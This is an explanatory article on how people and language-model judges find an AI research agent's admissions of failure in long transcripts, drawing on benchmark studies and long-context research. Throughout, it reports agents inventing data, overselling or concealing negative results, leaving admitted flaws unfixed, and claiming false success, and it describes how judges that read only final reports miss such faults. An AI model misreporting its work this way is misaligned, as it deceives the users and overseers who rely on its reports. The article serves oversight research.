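# Finding an AI research agent's admissions of failure in long transcripts

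## What is a failure acknowledgment, and where does it appear in an agent's record?

An AI research agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a scientific question. It searches the literature, writes and runs code, and reads the output, repeating these steps until it produces a written report. The software around the model logs each step. Researchers read these logs because a tidy report can come from a broken experiment, and the log sometimes contains a failure acknowledgment, which is a statement by the agent that its method failed or that its result cannot support its claim. The number of acknowledgments found can depend on whether a person or another language model looks for them, and on how much of the log that reader sees at a time.

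Here, a run is one complete attempt by an agent at one research task. Its transcript records, in order, the instructions, the agent's reasoning where the software logs it, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. The final report is the document the agent hands over at the end. A coder is whoever labels a transcript, and a judge is a language model that does this job.

### The parts of a transcript, and how long they get

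The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes the transcript layout for a common type of agent called ReAct. The transcript opens with a system message that gives the agent its role and context, followed by a user message with the task. The agent's first message can have up to three fields: hidden reasoning, commentary in plain text, and a tool call, such as a command to run a script. The tool's output comes next, then another message from the agent, and the loop repeats until the attempt ends. If the agent writes a message without a tool call, the software inserts a user message telling it to continue, so user messages often don't come from a person.

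Larger set-ups have more places where an admission can appear. *Transect* (2026) presents software for reconstructing long runs. The software gives sub-agents (helpers that the main agent starts) separate lanes, marks where a human operator stepped in, and keeps the prompts that set up the run. A sub-agent may admit a failure that never appears in the main agent's commentary. During a long run, some agent software also replaces the earlier part of the model's context with a summary, which is called compaction.

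An acknowledgment can appear in the agent's reasoning, its commentary, a code comment, or a file it writes. The likely location depends a good deal on the model. In the Institute's study, three of the nine models wrote commentary messages with a median length of nearly 1,000 characters. The others mostly wrote messages of 100 characters or fewer, and one of them left the commentary empty in more than three quarters of its messages. For a model like that, a coder who cannot see the reasoning must rely mostly on the files.

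The Institute ran its nine models ten times each on 71 cybersecurity puzzles, producing 6,390 transcripts. Most were between 100 and 800 messages long, and many had more than 10,000 words. A shorter page on the same study, the UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, describes many of them as the length of an entire novel, which would be several times longer. The transcripts with fewer than 100 messages tended to be the successful ones. This makes admissions of failure harder to count, because most of the text is in the failed attempts.

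Those were hacking puzzles, attempted by models released between February 2024 and May 2025. The largest recent collection for scientific research is AutoResearchEval, which Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They started with 5,878 published papers and ended with 100 tasks in seven scientific domains. The agent gets a description of what the field believed before the paper and what remained unexplained, but not the paper's method or findings. Seventy tasks are open-ended, and thirty have a numerical target to beat. Eight combinations of model and agent software attempted every task once, for 800 runs in all. Six of the combinations were built on Claude Code, one on Codex and one on Gemini CLI. The runs averaged 92.3 steps and contain about 73,000 tool calls in total. The longest logs exceed four million characters.

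Each run has six stages: ideation, literature retrieval, execution, analysis, writing, and the agent's review of its own work. Under its instructions, the agent must write a paper, `report.md`, with a Limitations section that covers what it did not test and anything that broke. In the review, which matters most here, it must reread the paper as a skeptical peer reviewer would and append a "Peer Review" section naming the single weakest point in the argument. It must then copy that verdict into a second file, `decision.json`. Three experts labelled failures in a sample of 50 runs, and a judge that they helped calibrate labelled all 800.

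### What counts as an acknowledgment

A failure acknowledgment is a statement by the agent that its own method, result or run failed or cannot support its claim. Suppose an agent has to find out whether satellite images improve forecasts of wheat yields, and it writes:

> "The test counties are also in the training data, so the accuracy in my results table is not evidence for anything."

That is a clear case because the agent wrote the statement, it concerns the agent's own result, and it withdraws the support for a claim. A false statement also counts, such as when an agent calls its own sound result worthless, although Fei and colleagues found almost no reviews of this sort. Awareness without a statement does not count. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) recounts a study in which agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best one. Their transcripts show that they knew about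 the practice, but a coder still has to find a sentence in which the agent concedes that the practice undermines the result.

Four kinds of passage look like acknowledgments and are not. In the wheat example, the log might contain an error message printed by a tool:

> "ValueError: could not convert string to float: 'n/a'"

Software produced this line, so it is evidence of a fault but not an admission of one. Other tool outputs can be much harder to recognise. In one AutoResearchEval run, the agent fetched a web page to get numbers for a meta-analysis. The fetching tool returned a note that the tables were unreadable, adding "I cannot fabricate or estimate these numbers." The first-person wording reads as if the agent were refusing to invent data, but the note came from the tool, and the agent went on to invent the numbers in its code.

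A debugging remark about a fault that the agent later fixes is a different matter, because here the agent really is talking about its own mistake:

> "The join dropped half the counties because their codes lost the leading zeros. Fixing that and re-running."

The final result no longer depends on the mistake, so the remark does not count as an acknowledgment. It would count if the agent had written only the first half and moved on without fixing the mistake, so a coder often cannot classify such a remark without knowing what happened afterwards. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that stopped using some strong image-restoration models because they hung, and blamed the hardware. Elsewhere in its log, the agent worked out that the hang came from "orphaned contexts from my kills", meaning processes it had carelessly stopped itself. It abandoned those models anyway and delivered a weaker one.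 Is the quoted remark debugging or an acknowledgment?

 Reasonable coders could disagree, since the agent admitted the cause of the trouble but never wrote that its delivered result had suffered from it.

Hedges lower the confidence of a claim and leave it standing:

> "Images appear to help, though the gain may be smaller in dry years."

A hedge can closely resemble a failure acknowledgment. One agent in AutoResearchEval compared two object detectors that both barely worked, with mAP scores of about 0.015 and 0.15, when a usable detector scores well above 0.5. The agent conceded that the "absolute mAP values are low" and then called the relative improvement the robust finding. A strict coder would not count this as a failure acknowledgment, because the agent admitted the bad number in order to defend its claim.

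The stock limitations paragraph is the look-alike that coders will meet most often in final reports:

> "Our data cover a limited period, and the findings may not generalise to other regions."

This would be true of nearly any study, and it is not an admission that anything went wrong in this one. However, the heading "Limitations" doesn't show whether a section admits a failure. Fei and colleagues found one report that listed five limitations but left out the two that invalidated the result. In another, the Limitations section contained a real admission: "the dataset, its cross interaction, and the saturating nonlinearity are all my construction." That agent had claimed that combining text with other data does not help, based on a dataset it had built in a way that might have made any benefit impossible.

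A negative result is not in itself a failure acknowledgment. If the wheat agent reports that images do not improve the forecast, its hypothesis has failed, but its method may be sound.

Searching for keywords does not solve these difficulties. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a keyword search on a related problem, finding refusals by agents in cybersecurity tasks. The search terms "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few cases but missed clear refusals that used other wording. The wording of acknowledgments probably varies at least as much. The AutoResearchEval instructions call for the review to be written in the third person ("The authors claim X, but..."), so a coder who looks only for the word "I" will miss many acknowledgments.

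### Unprompted and elicited statements

An acknowledgment is unprompted if the agent makes it without being asked, and elicited if it responds to a question or an instruction to review its own work. Some unprompted acknowledgments in the Institute's transcripts are flowery. After many failed steps, one model addressed its "dearest friend" and announced that "our attempt to reverse engineer the [redacted] system has been decisively thwarted". No one had asked it for an assessment, although the software regularly told idle agents to continue.

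*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides a large collection of elicited statements from real conversations between programmers and coding agents. In each case, a user disputed part of the agent's account of its work and the agent then conceded the point. In one, the agent had added code to create missing database tables and assured the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked again only when challenged, and found that its routine threw away every database command it was supposed to run.

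We can learn something about how readily agents volunteer bad news by counting unprompted acknowledgments, but the number of elicited ones depends heavily on how, and how insistently, someone asked. AutoResearchEval asks every agent for the weakest point of its argument. Even a sound study has a weakest point, so the coder has to judge whether the one named amounts to a failure. One agent didn't answer the question and left a note in the field that it was still "to be filled in".

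The AutoResearchEval instructions tell agents to note anything that "broke, stalled, or needed a workaround" while they are still running experiments, so a remark in the middle of the log may also be partly a response to the prompt. A coder should read the instructions before calling such a remark unprompted.

### Three things to count

Agents repeat themselves, so a study has to say what it is counting. A mention is each single statement. An event is each distinct failure that the agent admits, however often it does so. A run count is the number of runs with at least one admission. Here is what the wheat agent might leave behind in a single run:

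| Where | What the agent writes | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary, message 88 | "The test counties are in the training data, so this accuracy means nothing." | Leaked data |
| Reasoning, message 91 | "I can't defend the leaked score, but there is no time to retrain." | Leaked data |
| Commentary, message 140 | "The image model never converged. It predicts the same yield everywhere." | Failed training |
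| Final report, Limitations | "The image model did not converge." | Failed training |
| Final report, review | "Test counties leaked into training, so the headline accuracy is invalid." | Leaked data |

That makes five mentions, two events and one positive run. A coder who reads only the final report finds two of the five mentions but both events, and still marks the run as positive. Whether the coder undercounts therefore depends on the unit being counted.

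In real logs, the gap between mentions and events can be much wider. On ten unsolved tasks, the UK AI Security Institute's scans tagged 20–60% of the messages from three models as containing either a statement that the task could not be solved as given or a request to the user for information or instructions. In a transcript of several hundred messages, that could mean dozens of mentions of one event. Yang and colleagues merged statements of the same proposition about the same state of the work, and kept a link to every occurrence. They were counting the 395 disputed claims rather than the admissions that followed, but the same method would work equally well for acknowledgments.

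How well a coder does is usually expressed in two figures. Recall is the share of real acknowledgments that the coder finds. Precision is the share of the coder's flags that are real acknowledgments. Take 100 runs, 30 of which contain an acknowledgment, and a coder who flags 27 runs and is right about 21 of them. Recall is 21/30, or 70%, and precision is 21/27, or 78%. The coder's total of 27 is only three short of the truth, even though nine positive runs went unnoticed, because six wrong flags made up for most of the loss. In general,

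coder's count ÷ true count = recall ÷ precision,

so a coder undercounts whenever recall is lower than precision and overcounts whenever it is higher. A total that comes out right can hide a lot of mistakes in both directions.

The false-flag rate is the share of runs (or parts of runs) without an acknowledgment that the coder flags anyway. In the example it is 6 out of 70, or just under 9%. This rate is useful alongside precision because precision depends on how common acknowledgments are. If only 3 of the 100 runs contained one, the same coder would produce about eight false flags and two correct ones, and its count would be more than three times the true number.

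### Three ways of coding a run

Under the first design, the coder reads only the final report. This takes little effort, and most readers also encounter an agent's work this way. Even a careful coder will miss any admission that the agent made in its commentary but left out of the report.

When the whole transcript is read at once, the coder gets everything from the first instruction to the last message as a single input and labels the run as a whole. The coder can then check whether the agent fixed a fault it complained about, but may overlook a sentence in so much text. Accuracy may change with a passage's position in the input (a position effect) or with the input's length (a length effect). This design may be impractical for the largest logs, and Fei and colleagues told their judge to search the logs with special tools instead of reading them in full.

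The remaining design splits the transcript into chunks of one or more messages, and the coder labels each chunk separately. The usual rules for combining the labels are to mark the run as positive if any chunk has a flag, to add up the flags, or to merge flags that refer to the same failure. These rules can give quite different totals.

No known study applies all three designs to the same runs and counts acknowledgments, so the evidence on the designs is mostly indirect and comes from work on finding other brief events in long texts.

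### A load forecast with a broken baseline

One real run from AutoResearchEval shows how the designs differ. The agent had to forecast the energy load of a building's heating and cooling, and test whether a light, interpretable model could beat a deep neural network. It downloaded a real energy dataset and split it strictly by time so that no future data leaked into training. It then compared two generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input, with an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. The agent opens its abstract by reporting that the slimmer additive model beats the LSTM by 22.4%.

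The arithmetic is right, but the LSTM had learned very little. Its R², the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for, was 0.076, and the agent itself noted that more than 0.6 is typical. A model that always predicted the average would have done almost as well. The additive model's 22.4% improvement over the LSTM therefore shows that the LSTM is broken and gives almost no information about the additive model. The agent recognized this in its peer-review section, where it wrote that "the central claim rests on a baseline that is almost certainly broken" and called the headline finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the LSTM or added a naive forecast that repeats the last observed value, which Fei and colleagues estimate would have taken a single line. It did neither, and it left the 22.4% figure in the abstract.

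What a coder records from the final report alone depends on how much of the file counts as the report. The instructions put the peer review at the end of `report.md`, so a coder who reads the entire file finds one mention and one event and marks the run as positive, while one who stops after the abstract records nothing. If the benchmark's designers had kept this self-review in a separate file, reading the full report would not have been enough either.

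If the agent followed its instructions, a coder with the whole transcript should see the admission at least twice, once when the agent writes the review into the report and again when it copies the verdict into `decision.json`. These passages still count as one event and one positive run. A judge given the full transcript will record a negative run if it misses both passages.

If the coder works in chunks, the two copies may fall into different chunks and each be flagged. The run is still positive, but the event is counted twice unless someone merges the duplicates. Another chunk may contain the output where the LSTM's poor score first appears. A coder may infer from that score that the baseline is broken, but flagging the chunk would be an error because the agent has not yet admitted anything.

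The acknowledgment in this run was elicited. A review stage required the agent to name the weakest point in the argument, and it named the broken baseline. This shows that the agent could recognise the flaw when told to look for one, but not whether it would have mentioned it unprompted.

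## What does a coder miss by reading only the final report?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the acknowledgments a coder misses because the agent left them out of its final report. AutoResearchEval comes closest, but its figures mostly describe a slightly different behaviour, in which the agent admits a serious flaw, often in the report itself, and then states its conclusion as if the flaw did not exist.

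### Admissions that leave the conclusion untouched

Fei and colleagues sorted the failures in their 800 runs into 45 patterns and counted the runs in which their judge found each one. In the most common pattern, found in 82.5% of runs, the agent noticed a flaw during its self-review and did not correct it. In 78.1% of runs, the agent oversold its findings and concealed negative results or failed attempts. In 60.8%, it noted contrary evidence during the analysis but ignored it in the conclusions.

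The 82.5% figure is the closest published equivalent to a count of runs in which the agent acknowledged a failure. The appendix defines the pattern as "identifying severe flaws during review but failing to fix them before delivery", so a run qualifies only if the agent recognised the flaw. Taken at face value, the figure means that 660 runs contain at least one elicited acknowledgment. Runs in which the agent found a flaw and then withdrew its claim would add to that total.

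One of the 660 was a chemistry run by Claude Opus 4.8. The agent modelled a process that favours one of two mirror-image forms of a molecule, and reported a "robust" energy difference of about 2.0 kcal/mol between them, compared with exactly zero in a control model. In its review, the agent wrote that the control had returned zero "BY CONSTRUCTION", because the sampling had produced identical sets of poses for the two forms. It also wrote that individual energies scattered by about 9 kcal/mol and that one random seed had given the wrong sign. The agent left all of this out of its conclusion. The benchmark's automatic scorer gave the run full marks, and a coder who read only the conclusion would have recorded none of these problems.

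Fei and colleagues do not count how often the admission appears inside the report. Since the review belongs in `report.md`, a coder who reads the whole file should usually find it. However, the published instructions tell the agent to search the web, and agents had no web access on the thirty tasks with a numerical target, so the instructions seem to be written for the seventy open-ended tasks. Those seventy tasks account for only 560 runs, so at least 100 of the 660 flagged runs must come from the other thirty, where the agent may not have been told to put a review in a report.

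The 82.5% figure may also be too high as an estimate of acknowledgments. The agents had to name a weakest point in every case, and the judge decided which of these points were severe. The judge was instructed to flag cases where an agent names its core defect and then delivers the finding unchanged, and its prompt said that agents do this "frequently". An automatic checker also normally rejected any analysis that listed fewer than three faults in the review stage, so the judge had to find three in almost every run. It had four common labels for them, since two of the taxonomy's six patterns for that stage hardly ever occurred. Each fault needed evidence such as a line number or an exact value, which makes outright invention less likely, but the judge probably included some minor flaws to meet the quota.

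The judge's accuracy on this pattern is unknown. Fei and colleagues compared it with human experts on 50 runs but reported agreement only for all 45 patterns together (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They describe the group of patterns that includes uncorrected flaws as lower-confidence, because labelling it requires a judgment about the agent's reasoning. Concealed negative results and ignored evidence belong to a different group, which that warning doesn't cover, but the judge's accuracy on each of them is also unknown.

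Those other two rates are easy to misread. "Concealing negative results" covers exaggeration as well as omission. The appendix illustrates it with the two barely working object detectors, whose poor scores the agent reported openly. Even when an agent leaves a negative result out of the report, it may never have acknowledged that result in its log. The 60.8% figure does require an acknowledgment, but in both of the runs that Fei and colleagues use to illustrate it, including the load forecast with the broken baseline, the acknowledgment was in the report's own review section. A coder reading only the report would have found it by reading to that section.

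The rates also vary between models in a way that could mislead a report-only study. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the fewest runs with an uncorrected admission, 60 out of 100, while Qwen3.7-Max had 92. Gemini's lower count may mean that its agents admitted less, not that its research was the soundest of the eight. The judge found that Gemini also had the most runs that oversold their findings (88) and the most that omitted a critical limitation (79).

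### Runs that end without a usable report

Some runs end without a final report, so a coder who reads only reports has nothing to code. In one, an agent running Qwen3.7-Max simulated how people and AI systems process archives. After getting a result, it decided that its metric was flawed because it "trivially rewards AI-only" processing, which was 8.5 times faster. The agent wrote a second simulation with a better metric, found it too slow, and was still simplifying it when the run ended with no deliverable. The agent's criticism of its first metric appears only in the log, and it was more than a debugging remark because the agent never completed the fix.

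Fei and colleagues found a delivery failure in 25.1% of runs. This category ranges from a missing bracket that made `decision.json` unreadable to no output at all, so we can't tell from it how many reports were missing. A report-only study should still publish the number of missing reports separately. Coding a missing report as "no acknowledgment" would make the least successful runs look as if they had the least to admit.

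### A controlled test of judging from the last message

In AutoResearchEval, nobody knows for certain which runs contain which flaws. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) instead uses runs built with exactly known faults. In these runs, an agent uses seven tools to handle refund requests at a simulated customer-support desk. The agent's written procedure is to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, check eligibility, either refund the authorised amount or escalate the case, and then reply.

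A fixed script produces correct runs. A program then makes one edit to a correct run, such as deleting the eligibility check, and replays the edited sequence so that the tool outputs are genuine. Each faulty run therefore differs from its matching correct run only by the fault and its consequences. The test set has 400 runs: 100 correct ones and 50 for each of six kinds of fault. Four kinds leave the final reply unchanged. The other two replace it with a holding message or add an invented promise to it.

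Mohammadi gave one judge, a model with 14 billion parameters, only the customer's request and the agent's reply, and instructed it in the prompt not to treat the unseen steps as evidence of a fault. A second judge, using the same model, saw every step and had to check each one.

On the four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged, the reply-only judge had a recall of 34% to 76%. These figures show only how often it flagged replies, whether or not the run was faulty, because it received exactly the same text for the faulty run as for its clean twin.

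To expose this, Mohammadi uses a measure called paired discrimination. Write 1 if the judge flags a run and 0 if it does not. Then, over n pairs,

paired discrimination = (1/n) × sum of (flag on the faulty run − flag on its clean twin).

The score is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of their clean twins that it flags. A perfect judge scores +1. A judge that flags everything, flags nothing or guesses at random scores 0. The calculation here uses the 251 faulty runs whose twins were also in the test set.

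| Fault | Reply changes? | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: paired discrimination | Step-checking judge: recall | Step-checking judge: paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool called | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Invented product code | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Eligibility check skipped | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Unauthorised amount refunded | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
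| Stopped too early | Yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Invented promise in reply | Yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

The reply-only judge's recall was fairly high for skipped eligibility checks and low for wrong tools, but the difference comes from where the faults were placed and doesn't show that the judge is better at noticing skipped checks. The judge tended to flag replies that granted a refund: it flagged 13 of 17 clean runs with a full refund, and none of 50 clean runs in which the agent escalated because the refund window had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Skipped checks and wrong amounts can occur only where a refund is due, so these faults landed in runs that the judge was likely to flag anyway.

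Recall was also unstable. When Mohammadi reran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model, recall on the four kinds of fault fell to between 20% and 26%. Paired discrimination was zero in both runs.

Separating serious faults from harmless ones does not solve the problem. The judge that read only the final reply flagged 84% of the faults that led to a wrong outcome for the customer and 45% of those that did not. The paired figures are +0.39 and +0.05, respectively. All of that discrimination comes from the two kinds of fault that change the reply, so the gap does not show that the judge can recognize serious faults in general.

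The two judges differed in both their instructions and their inputs, so Mohammadi also tested the remaining combinations. A judge told to check each step but shown only the reply still could not detect the hidden faults. A judge shown every step but asked only about the reply scored +0.69 on those faults, compared with +1.00 for the judge that was shown every step and told to check them. This suggests that a judge used to code transcripts needs both the log and instructions to examine it.

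### What this means for counting admissions

The agents in this experiment never admit anything, and their support-desk task has six steps, while a research run has hundreds. The percentages therefore do not apply to failure acknowledgments, but the argument about identical inputs does. Suppose the wheat agent writes in its commentary that the image model never converged but leaves this out of its report. Deleting that sentence from the log would not change the report. A report-only coder must then give both versions the same label, apart from random variation, so its paired discrimination for such admissions is zero, however capable the coder is.

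A coder who reads only the final report may still produce a count that looks reasonable. If 40 of 100 runs contain an acknowledgment that appears only in the log, and the coder flags half of all reports because their limitations paragraphs sound serious, the coder will flag about 20 of the 40 runs with an acknowledgment and 30 of the 60 without one. Recall is 50%, and the total of 50 is higher than the true 40, yet the coder has not found a single acknowledgment. Asking the coder to quote the sentence behind each flag would reveal this, since none of the quotes would be an admission.

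Real failures leave traces in the last message more often than the deliberately hidden faults suggest. Mohammadi also let a model handle 60 support requests itself. A rule-based check found 13 failures, and in all of them the agent stopped before finishing the job. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of these, while the step-checking judge flagged only 6. The reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that passed the check, against 4 for the step-checking judge, so some of its apparent success again came from flagging more readily in general. The check could not detect every kind of fault, so a few of the flags on passing runs may have been right.

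In *The more you automate, the less you see*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two open-source systems that carry out and write up research. They looked for unsuitable benchmarks, leaked data, misused metrics and results selected after the fact, and found these problems much easier to detect with the logs and code than from the paper alone. Those systems are now old, and the study looked for faults rather than admissions, and a fault can be visible in code even if the agent never noticed it.

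### Reports that are confidently wrong

A coder who reads only the final report depends on the agent to describe its work accurately. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* covers 9,876 runs by customer-service agents from eight model families. It sorts the failed runs into honest failure, ambiguous cases, and false success, where the agent claims to have completed a task but the system's records show it did not. Human annotators agreed with this classification 91.5% of the time.

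False success, in which the agent ends by claiming success on a task it failed, made up 45–48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom. A coder who relies on closing messages will find no admission in any of these cases. In telecom, the simulated customer could also act on the system, whereas in the other tasks only the agent could. The abstract does not establish that this caused the difference, but a gap this large is a reason not to apply a disclosure rate measured in one setting to another.

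The judges did not do much better when they saw more than the closing message. Advani tried five judges, five ways of prompting them, and a strong baseline that had the full task specification. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges gave higher completion scores to runs full of confident assertions, whatever the tool outputs showed. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen, but fell to 0.69 in a new domain without further examples.

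All of this concerns judging whether a task was completed, which is different from looking for admissions of failure, but a confident ending could plausibly sway a judge in either case. If an agent writes halfway through that its data are unusable and then ends with a polished summary, the judge may assume that the agent fixed the problem.

In research papers, the misleading claim is often a number. In Kim and colleagues' benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each attempted fifteen open scientific problems and wrote papers about them. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed a judge's integrity check. Kim and colleagues attribute most of the failures to claims of work the agent never did, or to numbers that contradict its records.

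*Beyond fabrication* traces where such numbers come from, using 256 hand-labelled numerical claims from 18 of these submissions. Of the numbers without proper support, about four in five did exist in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. Someone who reads only the agent's paper can't notice this. Even an automatic check that looks for the number somewhere in the files would accept 87–95% of the misattributed ones.

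The same study's checker, which tests whether the surrounding text identifies the right source, was usually correct when it certified a number (78 of 85 cases). But it certified only about a quarter of the claims, and human annotators could trace most of the rest. A coder who treated every uncertified number as false would have rejected more good numbers than bad ones.

A misattributed number affects a count of acknowledgments only if the agent noticed the mistake and wrote about it. Often it probably did neither. A coder who reads only the report may then be correct to record "no acknowledgment" even though the paper's main result is wrong. This is a reason not to measure the reliability of an agent's research by how many admissions it makes.

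### When the report contains too many apparent admissions

The errors so far have mostly been omissions, but report-only coding can also overcount admissions, especially when the instructions require every agent to write about limitations and criticise its own work. Nearly every report will then contain passages that sound like admissions, and a lenient coder may flag them all.

Agents can satisfy such a requirement without conceding much. In one AutoResearchEval run, a bug in the power analysis, which estimates how likely a study is to detect an effect, inflated the result to 23%. The standard formula gives about 8–14%. In its review, the agent praised this analysis as the paper's strongest contribution and named an interpretation it had already hedged as the weakest point. In another run, the agent had taken its central thesis from an existing paper. In its review, it conceded only that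 one causal link was "inferred, not directly observed" and did not question the thesis.

In both reviews, the agent answers the question it was asked without admitting that the study failed. Fei and colleagues found a superficial self-review in 39.9% of runs and a lack of adversarial perspective in 38.2%. A coder who counts any review section as an admission of failure will wrongly flag many of these runs.

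In the support-desk experiment, Mohammadi also tested a smaller judge with 8 billion parameters, which saw every step. It flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including all 100 clean ones. Its recall was 99%, and its precision was about 75% because three quarters of the test set was faulty. But its paired discrimination was about −0.01. A coder that flags every limitations section would get similarly high recall and precision in a collection where most reports contain an acknowledgment.

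However, it would be wrong to dismiss everything in these sections as boilerplate. One agent in AutoResearchEval had to train a vision system to guide a robot's grasp. Its decision file reported a success rate of 0% on 50 test bins and an average position error of 41 mm, when the target was under 10 mm. It also gave specific reasons: the agent had shrunk the images to 64 by 64 pixels, trained for 12 rounds where the original study used 139, and had no real annotated data. This is a plain acknowledgment that the run missed its objective, and a coder needs no transcript to find it. (The agent then drew the wrong lesson, declaring the hypothesis falsified in its strong form when its own attempt had been too weak to test it.)

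The grasping agent says what went wrong in this run and which result suffered, whereas a stock limitation would fit just as well in another paper. Coders could use this difference as a rough test, though it will fail for some sincere but vaguely worded admissions.

### When the final report is the right thing to code

The final report is the correct material for measuring what an agent told its readers. A scientist who receives only the paper never sees an admission in message 140, so counting that admission would make the agent appear more open with its readers than it was. The same is true for a customer who sees only the closing message.

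The researcher then has to decide what counts as telling the reader about a failure, since an agent can make a claim in its abstract and retract it in its review, as in the load forecast. For a study of disclosure, it makes sense to code the abstract, the conclusion and the full report separately, and to record whether each admission appears beside the claim it undermines. Files such as `decision.json` should count only if the intended reader would see them.

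A count based only on final reports cannot establish what the agent acknowledged over its whole run. It misses admissions that appear only in the transcript and includes any stock caveats the coder mistakes for admissions. Whether the total is too low or too high depends on how many there are of each. Coding the report and the transcript of the same runs by the same rules would show how many admissions the agent left out of its reports, provided that the coder can find them in the transcript.

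## Do language models still overlook short passages in long inputs?

An admission of failure may be a single line among hundreds of messages, so showing a judge the whole transcript helps only if the judge finds that line. In a 2023 experiment, language models often failed to use a passage in the middle of their input. This weakness is now small in the strongest models, at least for inputs of a few thousand words. Long inputs also cause other problems, some of which are probably more serious for anyone counting admissions of failure.

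### The original experiment

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave each model a question and a set of short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The 2,655 questions were real Google searches. A search system supplied the other passages by picking the most relevant ones that did not contain the answer. Each passage was at most 100 tokens (words or word fragments) long, or roughly 75 English words. Liu and colleagues moved the answer passage to different positions and measured how often the model's reply contained a correct answer.

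With 20 passages, three of the models had these accuracies:

| Model | Answer 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th | No passages | Answer passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% | 56.1% | 88.3% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 83.4% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% | 48.3% | 76.1% |

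GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy was highest when the passage with the answer came first, fell by 22 points towards the middle and partly recovered at the end. When that passage came tenth, the model did slightly worse than when it had no passages and had to answer from memory. This happened even though the inputs averaged only 2,946 tokens, or around 2,200 words.

Claude-1.3's accuracy differed by only about 4 points between the best and worst positions for the answer passage, but adding other passages still lowered it substantially. The model was right 76% of the time when it received only the answer passage, and about 60% of the time or less in every position when it also received 19 others.

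Liu and colleagues also checked some simple explanations for the U-shape. Models did better when the other passages were random rather than similar to the question, but they still had trouble with passages in the middle. Shuffling the other passages and telling the model that the order was random left the U-shape in place. Repeating the question before and after the passages barely changed the results, though it worked almost perfectly on a simpler task, looking up a random string of characters in a long list, where the model only needed an exact match. Repeating the coding instructions before and after the transcript in a judge's prompt probably won't help much, because acknowledgments rarely match the instructions word for word.

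### Why models neglect the middle

When a model produces the next token, it gives every earlier token a weight, called attention, which governs how much that token contributes. Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, measured the average attention that Vicuna, a model with 7 billion parameters, gave to each of 20 passages. Passages near the start and the end received more than those in the middle. This remained true after Hsieh and colleagues shuffled the passages, so their content could not explain it. Relevance had an effect too, because the tenth passage received more attention when it contained the answer. A simple sum described the pattern fairly well:

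attention to a passage = relevance of the passage + bias of its position + noise.

This suggests that the position bias can be removed by measuring the attention a dummy passage receives in the same position and subtracting it from the attention the real passage received. The difference depends on the real passage's relevance, apart from a constant that is the same for every passage.

Hsieh and colleagues tried this with the answer passage in the middle. When they ranked the 20 passages by raw attention, the answer passage was in the top three in 21% of cases. Ranking by corrected attention raised this to 68%. The correction also improved the models' answers by up to 15 percentage points. So the model's attention did reflect the middle passage's relevance, but position bias often hid it.

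Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle* (the same main title as the 2023 paper), trace the bias to what a model has to retrieve during training. They trained small models from scratch on lists of 64 words. In one task, the model had to reproduce the whole list in any order, so every word mattered equally. In the other, it had to reproduce only the last one to seven words before a cue.

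Models trained only on the first task reproduced nearly the whole list but tended to begin with its start. Models trained only on the second did best on words near the end. Two GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together showed a U-shaped curve, recalling words near the start and end better than those in the middle. A larger Llama model with the same training still reproduced nearly the whole list, although it began from both ends.

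The bias toward the start seems to come partly from the architecture. In models of this type, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the first tokens are available to all the later ones. The first tokens also tend to become "attention sinks", which attract a lot of attention even when they carry little meaning. When Salvatore and colleagues disrupted the sinks, early words lost their advantage, and the models got worse at reproducing whole lists but not the last few words. A T5 model, which reads its input in both directions, showed no bias toward the start.

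If training produces the curve, different training should flatten it. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) describes a test of this on another model with 7 billion parameters. The model was trained on questions whose answers were in segments of about 128 tokens within inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and it learned that any part of the input could matter. After this training, it lost much less information from the middle.

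### The position effect in 2026

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 2023 experiment with eight recent models. They used 500 questions in each of four languages. Each question came with 20 passages, and they tested the answer at the same five positions as in the table above. For each model, they report the gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions.

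In English, the gap was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.5 points for Qwen3-8B. The six larger models had gaps of 2.1 to 2.8 points. GPT-5.2's gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions out of 500, and about a tenth of GPT-3.5-Turbo's gap in 2023. Some of it may be chance, since the best of five positions would nearly always score slightly higher than the worst even if position had no effect. But Li and colleagues see a U-shape in most of the curves, so a small effect probably remains. Some gaps were larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic.

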